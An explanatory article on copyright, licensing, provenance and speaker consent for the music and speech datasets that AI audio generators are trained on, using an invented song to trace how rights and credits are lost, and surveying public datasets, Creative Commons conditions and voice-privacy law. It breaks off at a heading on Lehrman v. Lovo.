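# Consent, Licensing and Documentation for Music and Audio Datasets Used to Train AI

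## Who holds rights in a recording, and how audio becomes training data

AI systems that generate music or speech learn from large collections of recordings. A music generator such as Suno or Udio, two leading commercial services, takes a written description, and sometimes lyrics, and returns a finished song with singing. To train the model, the developer runs a very large number of existing songs through it and adjusts its parameters. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a corpus of more than 100 million songs, or over five million hours of audio, for a model from the Chinese company StepFun. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than six million hours for a model from Alibaba.

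Much of the music in AI training datasets is under copyright. A developer may need permission from several people for a single track, or it may rely on a legal exception and ask nobody. Either way, it might not keep a record that others can check.

### The rights in one song

In this invented example, Ilse and Dan wrote a song called "Second Ferry" together. Ilse belongs to GEMA, the German collecting society, which licenses works and collects payment for its members. Dan belongs to no society. Dan sings on the recording, and a hired drummer plays on it. A small label paid for the session and owns the recording. It released the track through a distributor, a company that delivers music to Spotify, Apple Music and similar services. Fans have since uploaded two copies to YouTube, a lyric video and a slightly sped-up version.

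Copyright law treats a recorded song as two works. The composition is the song as written, with its melody, harmony and lyrics. The sound recording, also called the master, is the particular performance that the label released. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, the composer and lyricist usually author the composition, and the performers, the producer or both author the recording. The Office's *Musical Works, Sound Recordings & Copyright* (2020) explains that different parties commonly own the two works and license them separately. If another band records "Second Ferry", a developer that trains on the cover copies Ilse and Dan's composition but not the label's recording.

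The composition has two writers, which complicates its rights. Under US law, each author of a joint work owns an undivided portion of the whole, according to the University of Illinois Library, and can exploit the work without the other's agreement. German law generally requires co-authors to agree. GEMA also manages Ilse's rights, so for the uses her membership covers, a developer would have to deal with GEMA for her rights and with Dan directly for his.

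As performers, Dan and the drummer have rights in what they played and sang, which they usually transfer to the label by contract. A session agreement written before music generators arrived may have no terms on training.

Dan's voice also identifies him, so laws on likeness apply and, in the EU, so do laws on personal data. Venable's *From Litigation to Deals* (2026), a law firm's note on music licensing, treats voice, image, name and likeness as a separate complication, and warns that permission for one product does not imply permission to train a model. For a recording of ordinary speech, rights in likeness and personal data may be the only ones the speaker controls.

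| Layer | Who usually controls it | In "Second Ferry" | Standard code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Songwriters, publishers, collecting societies | GEMA for Ilse, Dan for himself | ISWC |
| Sound recording | Label or artist | The small label | ISRC |
| Performance | Performers, or the label by contract | Dan and the drummer | IPN, which identifies the performer |
| Voice and personal data | The singer or speaker | Dan | None in general use |

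### Codes and fingerprints

An ISRC is a twelve-character code that identifies one recording. IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body, runs the system. According to IFPI's *Get ISRC*, the owner of a recording assigns its code, or a third party does so under an agreement. The code stays the same for the lifetime of the recording, even if the owner sells the rights, so IFPI tells users not to infer anything about rights from it. Whoever assigns the code must keep reference metadata, including the title, version, duration and publication date, as listed in IFPI's *Using ISRC*. Ownership information belongs in a separate database, which someone has to keep current.

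Compositions have their own code, the ISWC, which the international confederation of collecting societies developed with the standards body ISO. According to The MLC, the US body that collects streaming royalties for compositions, performers who register with a performers' rights organisation receive an eight-digit number, the IPN.

A developer that has the ISRC of "Second Ferry" must still find out which composition the recording contains, and nobody has built a worldwide database that links recording codes to composition codes. Senftleben's *Copyright Data Improvement for AI Licensing* describes the attempts: a joint venture of collecting societies in 2000, a European working group that began in 2008 and abandoned its global repertoire database in 2014, and a World Intellectual Property Organization project in 2011. The United States, however, got a comprehensive music rights database after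 a 2018 statute created The MLC. In Europe, a feasibility study that Senftleben cites estimated that data problems made at least 15% of Slovak, Estonian, Hungarian and Dutch works hard to exploit.

Identification codes are stored in databases and file tags, so they don't help with a fan's upload that has lost its tags. Acoustic fingerprinting instead identifies a recording from its sound. In a common method, software measures how much energy the audio has at each frequency over time and keeps only the strongest peaks. It turns pairs of neighbouring peaks, with the time gap between them, into short codes and looks these up in a reference database. The software reports a match when many codes from the clip match one reference track and line up at a constant time offset.

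Fingerprinting should recognise the fan's lyric video because the peaks tend to survive compression and noise. The sped-up copy is harder to match because the change shifts pitch and timing together. A cover version is a different recording and will not match at all, so finding covers takes other methods, which compare melody and harmony. Fingerprinting also requires access to the audio, so only the developer can run the check unless it publishes its corpus.

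### From recordings to a training corpus

Developers document their choice of sources less than any other step. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) compares 105 entries for music generation systems and can classify the training data for 43 of them only as undisclosed, in-house or web-collected. Chen and colleagues describe data collection for WanSong in one sentence about languages, styles and song lengths, and name no source. The training data for *DiffRhythm+* (2025), a song generator, started as 300,000 hours of recordings "from the internet". Suno said in a 2024 US court filing that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, as quoted in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025).

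The information that comes with a recording depends on how the developer obtained it. A label that delivers its catalogue under contract can attach an ISRC, an artist and an owner to every file, while a copy from YouTube comes with whatever the uploader typed. Even when a dataset starts from known releases, the link between audio and release can be indirect. *AllMusicCaps* (2026) matched 94,041 album reviews by artist and album name to entries in Discogs, an online catalogue of releases, then retrieved the audio from the YouTube links that Discogs lists for each release. For "Second Ferry", such a link might lead to the label's upload or to a fan's.

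The record of where audio came from can also be lost before a developer obtains the audio. *Open-Qwen-Music* (Yu and Yang, 2026) gives one of the fullest public accounts of building a music corpus, with record counts and hours for each of its 26 named sources. Some of those sources are copies hosted by third parties. For MusicCaps, a well-known set of music descriptions, Yu and Yang used a mirror with 326 audio candidates, while the official release has 5,521 metadata records. They note that citing MusicCaps does not document where the mirror's audio came from.

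Developers then filter out files that are damaged, too short or poor in sound. They may read file tags at this stage, but for reasons unrelated to rights. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes searching the tags for signs that someone converted an MP3 into a supposedly lossless file. The rest of its published checklist covers bitrate, loudness, stereo and frequency range, and none of the checks concerns ownership.

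Then the developer removes duplicates. Yu and Yang compared web addresses, checksums of the files' exact bytes, external identifiers and fingerprints of the decoded audio, in that order. This reduced 1,823,837 records to 1,481,301, a cut of about 19%. With three copies of "Second Ferry" in the pool, the process might merge the label's release with the lyric video and leave the sped-up copy as a separate track. If it keeps the fan's lyric video, the file with the ISRC is removed, and the connection to the label is lost unless the developer logs what it merged.

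A generator that takes written requests needs text to go with each recording it trains on, but few recordings have any, so developers produce it automatically. Software separates the voice from the accompaniment, transcribes the lyrics and finds the verses and choruses, and another model labels the genre, mood and instruments. Yu and Yang use twelve such stages and report that their genre labels were right 75.2% of the time on a test subset. A caption for "Second Ferry" might read "mid-tempo folk, male voice, acoustic guitar", which would help the model without naming anyone.

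Credits that have survived this far can still be lost at this point. *SegTune* (2025) describes a cleaning step in which a language model removes song metadata from lyric files, presumably so that the generator does not learn to sing the credits. Feng and colleagues list the contents of StepAudio's final training record: the language, the lyrics with timestamps, the section boundaries, measurements of the frequency range, and the transcription software's confidence. The list has no artist, owner, identifier code or licence. StepFun may keep a separate index that links to the original file, but the published description does not include one. Yu and Yang's record does retain a sample number and the name of the source dataset, but its "provenance" fields concern where the lyrics and tags came from.

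For training, software converts each song into a sequence of numbers. Qwen-Music uses 25 numbers per second, each with 32,768 possible values, so a four-minute song becomes 6,000 numbers. The model learns to predict each number from the text and the numbers before it. The trained model's parameters contain no list of songs, but a model can memorise some of its training material well enough to reproduce it. The Qwen Team ranks songs by quality within each genre, discards the bottom 1%, and concentrates the last stage of pre-training on the top tenth. A recording may therefore be used in several stages of training or only one.

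Fine-tuning comes next, in which developers steer the model towards results that people like. For StepAudio, Feng and colleagues wrote about 500 prompts, made four versions of each and generated four songs per version. Music experts ranked the songs, producing about 2,000 pairs of a better and a worse song, and training then pushed the model towards the better ones. Qwen-Music goes through a similar process, but other models do much of the scoring. A commercial service can also record which outputs its users prefer and use those preferences in fine-tuning. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that in September 2026, companies in the Universal and Sony groups alleged in a US complaint that Suno had developed its v6 model partly from the outputs and preference signals of earlier models. No court has ruled on this allegation.

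A corpus can also consist mostly of generated songs, in which case the original recordings are in another model's training data. *Muse* (2026) trains on 116,489 songs that Suno's V5 model produced from machine-written lyrics and style descriptions. Yu and Yang include Muse's songs among their 26 sources. If Suno trained V5 on "Second Ferry", the song could have had some influence on both projects, but a search of their files would not find the recording. Origin is lost more completely here than anywhere else in the process, because there is no missing tag to restore.

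### Three bases for using a song

A developer can rely on a licence, on a copyright exception that lets rightsholders refuse the use, or on one that does not.

A licence can cover only rights that the licensor holds. The small label can license its recording of "Second Ferry" but not the composition. The uses a licence covers also matter. Venable separates permission to train from permission for what users may do with the output, and both from rules on prompts that ask for a particular artist or voice. A developer may also find music under a public licence, such as a Creative Commons licence, which offers the same terms to everyone. However, the person who attached the licence may have had no right to do so. Stamatiadis, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *The Internet Archive Music Dataset*, therefore checked the licences declared on the Internet Archive against MusicBrainz, a public music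 database.

Under an exception with an opt-out, the developer may copy works unless the rightsholder has refused. The EU's text-and-data-mining exception for commercial users works this way, although Stober and Dornis argue that it does not cover training a generator. Under an exception without an opt-out, the rightsholder cannot block the copying by refusing. EU law has one for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and US developers invoke fair use, which courts judge case by case. These are all exceptions to copyright, so they do not settle any claim Dan has over his voice or his personal data.

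### Four things to verify

Ilse, Dan, the label or a researcher may want to check whether a developer used "Second Ferry", whether it had permission or a valid exception, whether it respected any refusal, and whether payment followed.

Testing whether a developer used a recording requires a precise definition of "use". The developer may have trained on the label's file, a fan's lyric video, a cover or the output of another model. The first two contain the label's recording. A cover contains the composition but not the label's recording, and generated output may contain neither. A search by ISRC would probably miss the fan's video, while audio fingerprinting would probably find it, if the developer ran the search and shared the result.

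To check permission, an outside party needs the licence and the name of whoever signed it. If the developer relies on an exception instead, the outside party needs to know how the developer obtained the audio and for what purpose. A company's announcement that it has licensed music does not show that the licence covers a particular song, or that it covers both the composition and the recording.

A developer may have copied a track before the label refused to allow its use for training, or taken it from a fan's YouTube page that the label does not control and where its objection does not appear. Showing that the developer respected the refusal requires the date of the copy and the address it came from, and merging duplicates can erase both.

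Payment can stop at any point along the chain. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a performers' union, sued several record companies, alleging that the companies had licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without notifying the union or paying musicians. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that no court has decided the claim. A developer that pays the label for "Second Ferry" has paid only for the recording, and whether the drummer receives any of that money depends on a session contract. Paying Ilse and Dan requires a separate licence for the composition, a link from the ISRC to the right ISWC, and a record of how they split the song.

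## Public music datasets and the licences attached to them

Commercial developers rarely publish a list of the songs they train on, but researchers publish music datasets that anyone can download and search. Some contain only links to recordings on YouTube or Spotify, with a description of each one. Others contain audio taken from sites where musicians share their work under open licences. The terms attached to a dataset of links apply only to the list, not to the music. An open licence on a recording is valid only if the person who chose it had the right to do so.

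### Lists of links

Google released AudioSet in 2017, before today's music generators, to train software to recognise sounds. It lists links to about two million YouTube clips, nearly half of them labelled as music. In *Stable Audio Open*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024) note that the generators AudioGen and AudioLDM were trained partly on AudioSet, and say they know of no disclosed licences for its audio.

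Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) built a much larger list, *DISCO-10M*, at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. They started with 18 well-known artists on Spotify, from Metallica to Bach, and followed the service's "fans also like" suggestions until they had about 400,000 artists. They took up to ten popular songs by each, searched YouTube for every song, and kept the videos whose length, text and sound were close enough to the Spotify version. This produced 15.3 million YouTube links for about 2.6 million songs. They downloaded audio to compare the sound, but published only links, descriptions and numerical summaries of the recordings.

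Lanzendörfer and colleagues did not notify any artists. An artist can email them to have entries removed, or can take the music off YouTube or Spotify, which breaks the link. Either way, the artist must first learn that the dataset exists. Emailing removes entries from the published list but not from copies that other people have already downloaded. Taking down a video loses the artist listeners and leaves fans' uploads in place, and DISCO-10M has almost six videos per song on average. Lanzendörfer and colleagues value this redundancy because it keeps the dataset usable when links break. It also means the label could delete its own video of "Second Ferry" and the fan's lyric video would stay on the list.

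LAION, a German non-profit that compiles open datasets for AI research, released a successor to DISCO-10M called LAION-DISCO-12M, with links to 12,648,485 songs by 250,516 artists (LAION, 2024). It searched YouTube Music directly because matching Spotify songs to YouTube videos had produced many wrong pairs in DISCO-10M. Since LAION collected the links afresh, an artist who had left DISCO-10M could reappear in the new list.

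Sleeping-DISCO-9M is aimed more directly at music generators. Ahmed, Radonjic and Rabby (2025) wanted a public equivalent of the private collections that large laboratories build, with famous artists and detailed information about each song. They copied song pages from the lyrics site Genius, using a tool that bypasses the site's bot protection, and then searched YouTube for the recordings. The dataset covers almost nine million songs by 648,118 artists. The public version leaves out the lyrics and Genius's annotations because Genius reserves the rights in them, but the compilers will share both with researchers whose intentions they have checked. They are less cautious about the recordings and publish links to them.

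All three teams describe their lists as intended for research, but only one chose a licence that rules out commercial use. Lanzendörfer and colleagues advise against commercial applications of DISCO-10M, yet they released it under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which allows them. LAION strongly advises against industrial use of LAION-DISCO-12M but released it under Apache 2.0, a software licence that allows such use. Sleeping-DISCO-9M is under CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, which prohibits commercial use. CDM (2026), a music technology site, argues that companies using these databases for generative AI are violating the databases' own licences. That is plausible for Sleeping-DISCO-9M but not for LAION-DISCO-12M. Even where a company did violate the licence, the complaint would belong to the people who compiled the list, not to the musicians.

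The compilers own no rights in the songs, so these terms neither permit nor restrict use of the audio. A company can use a download tool to collect the listed recordings from YouTube, and nothing in the resulting files shows that they came from a list marked for research. According to The Atlantic's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* (2026), some of these tools let developers bypass logins and advertisements, and using them breaches the platforms' terms of service.

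A company that downloads the audio for a commercial model also needs its own legal basis, because it cannot rely on the compilers' legal position. Ahmed and colleagues say they collected their data for research under European law, and in 2024 a Hamburg court accepted LAION's reliance on a research exception for an image dataset.

### Openly licensed audio

In 2009 WFMU, a freeform radio station in New Jersey, started the Free Music Archive, a website for music that artists release under permissive licences. In 2017 academic researchers published a dataset of 106,574 full-length tracks by 16,341 artists from the archive. They intended it for research on how software searches, sorts and analyses music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared* (2026). MTG-Jamendo (2019), built for training software to tag music by genre, instrument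 and mood, holds 55,609 full-length tracks by 3,565 artists from the music site Jamendo.

The musicians in both datasets chose their licences before anyone could buy a song generated from a text prompt. They were mostly deciding whether strangers could share their work, play it in a podcast or remix it. An artist can stop offering a track under a Creative Commons licence, but the licence is irrevocable, so people who already have the track keep their permission.

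Stamatiadis and colleagues built the Internet Archive Music Dataset (2026) from 548,000 files on the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. They cut the files into 4.1 million captioned segments, about 34,800 hours in all. They kept an upload if its licence field pointed to any Creative Commons licence or its description contained the words "creative commons". They then excluded uploads under CC BY-NC-ND, because its ban on derivatives could cover training a generator.

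The filter, as described, has two gaps. It would keep an upload under CC BY-ND, although the same reasoning applies to that licence. It would also keep an upload whose description mentions Creative Commons but has no licence link, whatever its terms were.

### What the Creative Commons conditions mean for training

A rights holder who applies a Creative Commons licence can choose at most three of its four conditions, because no-derivatives and share-alike cannot be combined. The abbreviations in a name like CC BY-NC-SA show which conditions apply. With CC0, a separate tool, the holder gives up their rights as far as the law allows. Developers have to follow the licence conditions only if they need copyright permission, which they do not if an exception such as fair use covers the copying.

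If no exception applies, most of the licence conditions depend on whether a trained model, or a song it generates, counts as an adaptation of the training music. The answer depends on copyright law, because the licences use it to define an adaptation.

| Condition | Rule | If a model or its output is an adaptation | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution (BY) | Credit the creator when sharing the work or an adaptation | The developer must credit the musicians when it releases the model or output | The developer owes credit only if it shares the recordings |
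| Non-commercial (NC) | No use aimed mainly at commercial gain | Selling the model or its output breaks the condition | Copying music to train a commercial model still breaks it |
| No derivatives (ND) | No sharing of adaptations | The developer may not release the model or output | No effect on the model |
| Share-alike (SA) | Share adaptations only under the same licence | The model or output must carry that licence | No effect on the model |

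The non-commercial condition limits copying itself, so a company that copies tracks under that condition to build a paid service has a problem whatever the legal status of the resulting model. The case is harder if a university copies the tracks for research and publishes a model trained on them, and a company that never copied the music then builds a paid service on that model. This could happen with the Internet Archive dataset, since the example record on Télécom Paris' *Internet Archive Music Dataset* page is an album under CC BY-NC-SA.

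The no-derivatives condition varies by licence version. Version 4.0, from 2013, lets people make adaptations privately and forbids only sharing them. Earlier versions, which many older tracks carry, gave no permission to adapt at all. Stamatiadis and colleagues excluded CC BY-NC-ND music, which is cautious under either version because it assumes that a generator might be an adaptation.

Share-alike terms could also conflict within a mixed collection. An adaptation of a CC BY-SA or CC BY-NC-SA track must carry the same licence as the track. If a model is an adaptation of its training music, a developer that trained it on both kinds of track could not publish it without breaking one of the licences.

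Developers can avoid most of these questions by using only material with no conditions attached. In *Does Notation Matter?*, Poltronieri, Spanio and colleagues (2026) trained models on written scores that were in the public domain or under CC0, and they say this allowed them to release every model without licensing restrictions.

### Whether the licensor had the right to license

Anyone with an account can upload music to the Internet Archive and declare a licence for it. If a fan uploads "Second Ferry" and marks it CC BY, the licence does not bind the small label, Ilse or Dan, because the fan had no rights to license. A developer that relied on the licence in good faith would still have copied the recording without permission. The developer would probably have no claim against the fan under the licence, since Creative Commons licences do not guarantee that the licensor owns the work.

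Even the true owner of a recording may be able to license only part of what a developer needs. If the label itself released "Second Ferry" under CC BY, the licence would cover its recording but not Ilse and Dan's composition. Similarly, a band that records a cover of a famous song at home owns the recording and can license it, but can't license the song.

Stamatiadis and colleagues tried to find such conflicts by matching artist names and file names to MusicBrainz. They flagged a file as very likely copyrighted if a match led to a composition with an ISWC, and as possibly not under a Creative Commons licence if only other works by the same artist had ISWCs. Files without a reliable match kept the licence declared by the uploader.

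The flags are useful warnings, but they don't establish who owns the rights. Music under a Creative Commons licence is normally still in copyright, so the "copyrighted" flag means that the uploader probably had no right to license the music. A songwriter can register a composition and also release it openly, and the song would then be wrongly flagged. The check could also miss a song by an obscure writer if it has no MusicBrainz entry. Stamatiadis and colleagues accept that errors may remain, and leave users of the dataset responsible for complying with copyright law.

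### How Stability AI filtered its open data

Stability AI ran a more thorough check for Stable Audio Open, a 2024 model that generates up to 47 seconds of sound or music from a text description. Evans and colleagues trained it on recordings from the Free Music Archive and Freesound, a site where people share sounds.

Much of Freesound is not music, so the Stable Audio Open researchers first used PANNs, a neural network that labels sounds, to find the recordings that were. They counted a recording as music if music-related labels scored above 0.15 for at least 30 seconds. They chose this threshold by testing it on Free Music Archive tracks to make sure it missed none. They then sent the recordings they had identified to a content-detection company, which they do not name, and removed the ones it flagged. Most of those were field recordings with copyrighted music in the background, and whoever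 makes such a recording owns the recording but not the music.

They treated the Free Music Archive differently because everything in it is music. They searched a large database of copyrighted music for matching metadata, and people reviewed each possible match. The final dataset contained 486,492 recordings, or 7,300 hours:

| Licence | Freesound | Free Music Archive |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | 266,324 | 4,907 |
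| CC BY | 194,840 | 8,967 |
| CC Sampling+ | 11,454 | None |
| Total recordings | 472,618 | 13,874 |
| Hours | 6,330 | 970 |

The final dataset contains nothing under a non-commercial, no-derivatives or share-alike licence, which avoids most disputes over licence conditions. The exception is Sampling+, a retired Creative Commons licence that allows people to transform a work commercially but to distribute the whole work only non-commercially. It was not written with model training in mind, and how it applies to training is uncertain.

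The 30-second rule left a gap in the Freesound check. The Freesound recordings that Evans and colleagues kept average about 48 seconds, and their most common tags include "single-note", "drum" and "loop". If someone had cut a 15-second loop from a commercial record and uploaded it as their own, it could not have reached 30 seconds of music, so it would have gone into the training set without the company checking it.

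If the company matched audio fingerprints, as such companies usually do, it would have missed cover versions and anything outside its reference database. A metadata search can catch a cover that keeps the original title, but it misses a recording uploaded under a false name. Neither would be likely to find a song from a label too small to appear in the databases. A recording that passes has no known conflict, but its uploader may not have owned it and its songwriters may not have agreed.

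Stability published with the model the credits that the licences require, so a musician can look for a CC BY recording by name. More than half of the recordings are under CC0, which requires no credit, so a list limited to required credits would omit them.

The restriction to open licences reduced quality somewhat. On instrumental music, Stable Audio Open scored 96.5 on a measure of distance from real recordings, where lower is better. Stable Audio 2.0, which has a similar design, scored between 71 and 81, depending on output length. Stamatiadis and colleagues trace its training data to AudioSparx, a commercial licensing platform. Evans and colleagues say that training only on open data may limit what Stable Audio Open can do with music.

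Stability's published procedure covers only its 2024 open model. *How did 3 datasets quietly scrape millions of songs for AI training?* (2026), from the music industry newsletter STVDIO, lists agreements with Warner and Universal together with the Free Music Archive for the company's commercial products. It gives no source, and a list of partners would not show which songs the company used or how it checked them.

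### The Atlantic's searchable database

In June 2026 The Atlantic added music to AI Watchdog, its public search tool for datasets that circulate among AI developers. The journalist Alex Reisner had found four music datasets by reading developers' papers and searching data-sharing sites: LAION-DISCO-12M, Sleeping-DISCO-9M, the Free Music Archive dataset, and a list of more than 100,000 links to songs on Spotify and YouTube. STVDIO says the compilers of the last list are anonymous. Music Business Worldwide puts the total at more than 21 million recordings, by artists from the Beatles and Taylor Swift to tens of thousands of lesser-known musicians.

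People have downloaded the datasets thousands of times, but Reisner could identify users of only one, the Free Music Archive dataset. Google has written about training models on it, and Stability used part of it. It is also the only one of the four whose audio came with licences. Developers keep their training data secret, so it is unclear who used the other three.

Many musicians searched for their own names and took the results as proof that their music had been used. Ross (2026), in *Artists can now check whether their music has been used* in the dance music magazine Mixmag, reported that The Atlantic's search tool had identified 238 tracks by the singer SZA that "were used to train AI models". The article also quotes the notice beside the search box, where The Atlantic warns that a match is not definitive proof of use because companies may leave works out when they train. According to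 the notice, some datasets also contain several copies of a work, so 238 entries may represent fewer than 238 songs.

A track can get a match in the search tool without having been used to train a particular model. Stability kept only 13,874 of the 106,574 tracks in the Free Music Archive dataset, about 13%, for Stable Audio Open. A track with a non-commercial licence would get a match but should not be in that model's training set.

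A match in a link list is weaker still, because the entry may lead to a deleted video or a different song. One match that Ahmed and colleagues publish as an example pairs a search for "Messing With My Head" by Ashwin Mentoor with a video of Mentoor covering another singer's song. A developer that followed that link would get a different recording and someone else's composition. A match does establish that the song was on a list that developers could easily obtain, which may give an artist a reason to ask a company directly.

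A song's absence from the four datasets doesn't show that it wasn't used for training either, as Electronic Groove's *The Atlantic expands AI Watchdog with music dataset search tool* points out. The four datasets are a small part of what developers use. The Atlantic reports that Google trained a model on 44 million tracks in 2022, more than twice as many as the four datasets combined. Companies can also collect music without any public list. Mixmag's *AI music generator Suno scraped "millions of songs" from YouTube and Deezer* describes a data leak that revealed over two million clips in Suno's training data. Google says it trained Lyria 3, its music generator, on material it has a right to use under YouTube's terms, its partner agreements and the law. CDM takes this to mean that music uploaded to YouTube may be in the training data, in which case an artist would learn as much by searching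 YouTube Music as by searching the four datasets.

The search tool can only cover public datasets, so the people who disclose their lists face the most criticism. CDM warns that focusing only on these datasets risks punishing disclosure. Lanzendörfer and colleagues had given openness as a reason for releasing DISCO-10M, since a public list lets people see how easily a private company could build the same thing. According to STVDIO, Sleeping AI, the group behind Sleeping-DISCO-9M, shut down its website within about a week of the article.

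## Consent from speakers in voice and speech datasets

Suppose Dan, who sings on "Second Ferry", spends an hour talking about the song on a friend's podcast. The friend made the recording, probably owns the copyright in it, and is happy for anyone to copy it. Dan has little basis for a copyright objection, because copyright protects the recording and not the sound of his voice. But a company could use the recording to identify him or to build a synthetic version of his voice. Consent for music is difficult because several owners have to agree, whereas with speech the one owner may readily agree without the speaker ever hearing about it.

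Cloning a voice now takes very little audio. Google's Chirp 3 needs as little as ten seconds, according to *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), which the Chicago law firm Loevy & Loevy filed for seven journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators. Software turns a short sample into a compact description of the speaker's voice, and a speech generator uses that description to read any text aloud in a matching voice. The generator has learned from many speakers how voices differ, so it can imitate people whose recordings it never trained on. A convincing clone of someone's voice therefore doesn't prove that their recordings were in the training data.

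### What the speakers agreed to

Speech datasets differ in how the compilers found the speakers and what the speakers accepted.

| Corpus | Speakers | What they accepted | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Volunteers reading short sentences for Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox | Release under CC0 | Speech recognition |
| LibriVox | Volunteers reading old books aloud | Release into the public domain | Free audiobooks |
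| VCTK | About 110 readers recruited by the University of Edinburgh | Recording sessions for a speech corpus | Speech synthesis |
| VoxCeleb | More than 7,000 celebrities in YouTube videos, mostly interviews | Nothing specific to the dataset | Recognising who is speaking |
| GigaSpeech | People in audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos | Nothing specific to the dataset | Speech recognition |
| AudioSet | People in YouTube clips | Nothing specific to the dataset | Recognising sounds |

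LibriVox volunteers gave the broadest permission. LibriVox tells them that anyone may use their recordings for any purpose, including selling them. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett et al., 2025) found LibriVox or datasets derived from it in 35 of 59 speech papers. One derivative, LJSpeech, contains about 24 hours of one volunteer reading, and developers have used it for years to train and compare speech generators. That volunteer agreed to any use, but someone recording a public-domain book for listeners is unlikely to have expected their voice to become a standard synthetic voice.

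Mozilla told Common Voice volunteers that they were helping computers to understand speech, but it releases the recordings under CC0, which also allows developers to train speech generators on them. Mozilla makes people who download the data promise not to identify the speakers, but this doesn't stop anyone from synthesising a similar voice.

Generative use was most clearly foreseeable for the VCTK readers, whom Edinburgh researchers recorded to build synthetic voices. Commercial developers also hire readers, and may have a consent process for them but not for other speakers. Google requires people whose voices it clones to record a statement that begins "I am the owner of this voice". In 2024, Google wrote that it had first trained the model behind NotebookLM's podcast-style audio on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, then refined it on a much smaller set of conversations between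 voice actors. Loevy & Loevy's clients allege that Google did not name a source for the larger set or ask the speakers in it for consent.

For VoxCeleb, Oxford researchers downloaded YouTube videos of a list of celebrities and used software to find the segments in which each celebrity was visibly speaking. The process did not include contacting anyone. Celebrities giving interviews expect an audience, but they probably don't expect their voices to be collected and labelled for speaker identification. GigaSpeech disclaims ownership of its audio and offers it for non-commercial research, which leaves the speakers in the same position as the musicians on the link lists.

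Withdrawal works poorly in all these cases. A Common Voice volunteer can ask Mozilla to remove recordings from future releases, but people who downloaded earlier releases still have them. LibriVox readers have permanently placed their recordings in the public domain. Deleting a clip listed in AudioSet has the same limits as deleting a track in the music link lists, and a speaker who did not upload the clip must persuade the uploader to delete it.

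### The Spotify Podcast Dataset

Spotify gave researchers about 105,000 English podcast episodes from 2020 and added 123,000 Portuguese episodes in 2022. According to its page for the dataset, Spotify chose episodes at random from its catalogue and kept those that were mostly speech. Researchers had to sign a data-sharing agreement and could use the audio only for non-commercial purposes. Spotify does not describe asking the podcasters or their guests for consent, or any way for a speaker to have an episode removed.

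*Cem Mil Podcasts* (Tanaka, Clifton and colleagues, 2022) explains that the dataset includes only shows that Spotify owned and operated, "for copyright reasons". This settles the position of the company that distributes a show, but a guest usually owns nothing in the episode. *The Spotify Podcast Dataset* (2020) presents its collection as material for searching, segmenting and summarising spoken documents, so guests could not have inferred from the published purpose that it might be used for voice generation.

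Spotify has since removed its podcast dataset from public access, as Agnew and colleagues note, but by September 2022 it had already shared the English part with more than a thousand research groups. Because recipients signed agreements, Spotify should know who they are and could ask them all to delete the files, which the compilers of a freely downloadable list cannot do. Outsiders cannot see who the recipients are or whether any of them deleted their copies. In June 2026, Spotify's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, still described the podcasts as available for research.

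A podcaster with access to the dataset could search it by show, publisher or episode title. Dan would have to search the transcripts for his name, because the metadata has no field for speakers.

*Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (2024) describes a more cautious design. The compilers downloaded 1.3 million episodes from public feeds but share only transcripts and other derived data. A transcript cannot be used to clone a voice, but it can reveal what an identifiable person said. The compilers relied on the episodes being publicly available rather than on the speakers' consent.

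### Data protection, biometric privacy and likeness

EU data-protection law, the GDPR, treats a recording of an identifiable person as personal data, whoever owns the copyright, so a developer needs a legal basis for using it. One is consent, which must be specific and informed, and which the speaker can withdraw at any time. Another is the developer's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the speaker's. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, accepted that developers may sometimes rely on legitimate interests to train AI models. It also advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so a speaker's rights may extend to the model. A developer that gets recordings from a source other than the speakers must normally inform the speakers, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

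Stricter rules apply when a company processes biometric data to identify someone uniquely, and explicit consent is one of the few ways to satisfy them. Training a speaker-recognition system on VoxCeleb fits this description well, but training a general speech generator fits it less well because the developer usually wants natural speech regardless of who is talking. The same recording can therefore get different protection depending on how the developer uses it.

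Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) applies to "voiceprints". Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data. Individuals can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, although a 2024 amendment limits how often one person can recover. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a voiceprint differs from a simple recording because making one involves analysing vocal characteristics to identify or distinguish a speaker. Companies and speakers disagree about whether training a speech model involves such analysis.

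Likeness laws mostly concern what a company does with a voice after training. New York requires written consent to use a living person's voice for advertising or trade. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, also covers simulations of a voice. California and New York law makes some contract clauses on digital replicas unenforceable if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or union. Speakers can use these laws more easily than a rule about training, because they can hear an imitation.

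David Greene, a former host on the US public radio network NPR, sued Google, claiming that a NotebookLM voice imitates his. Google has said that it based the voice on a paid actor. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge overruled Google's demurrer in October 2026. A demurrer is an argument that a complaint would fail even if the facts it alleges were true, so the ruling lets the case continue without deciding where the voice came from.

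### Lehrman v. Lovo

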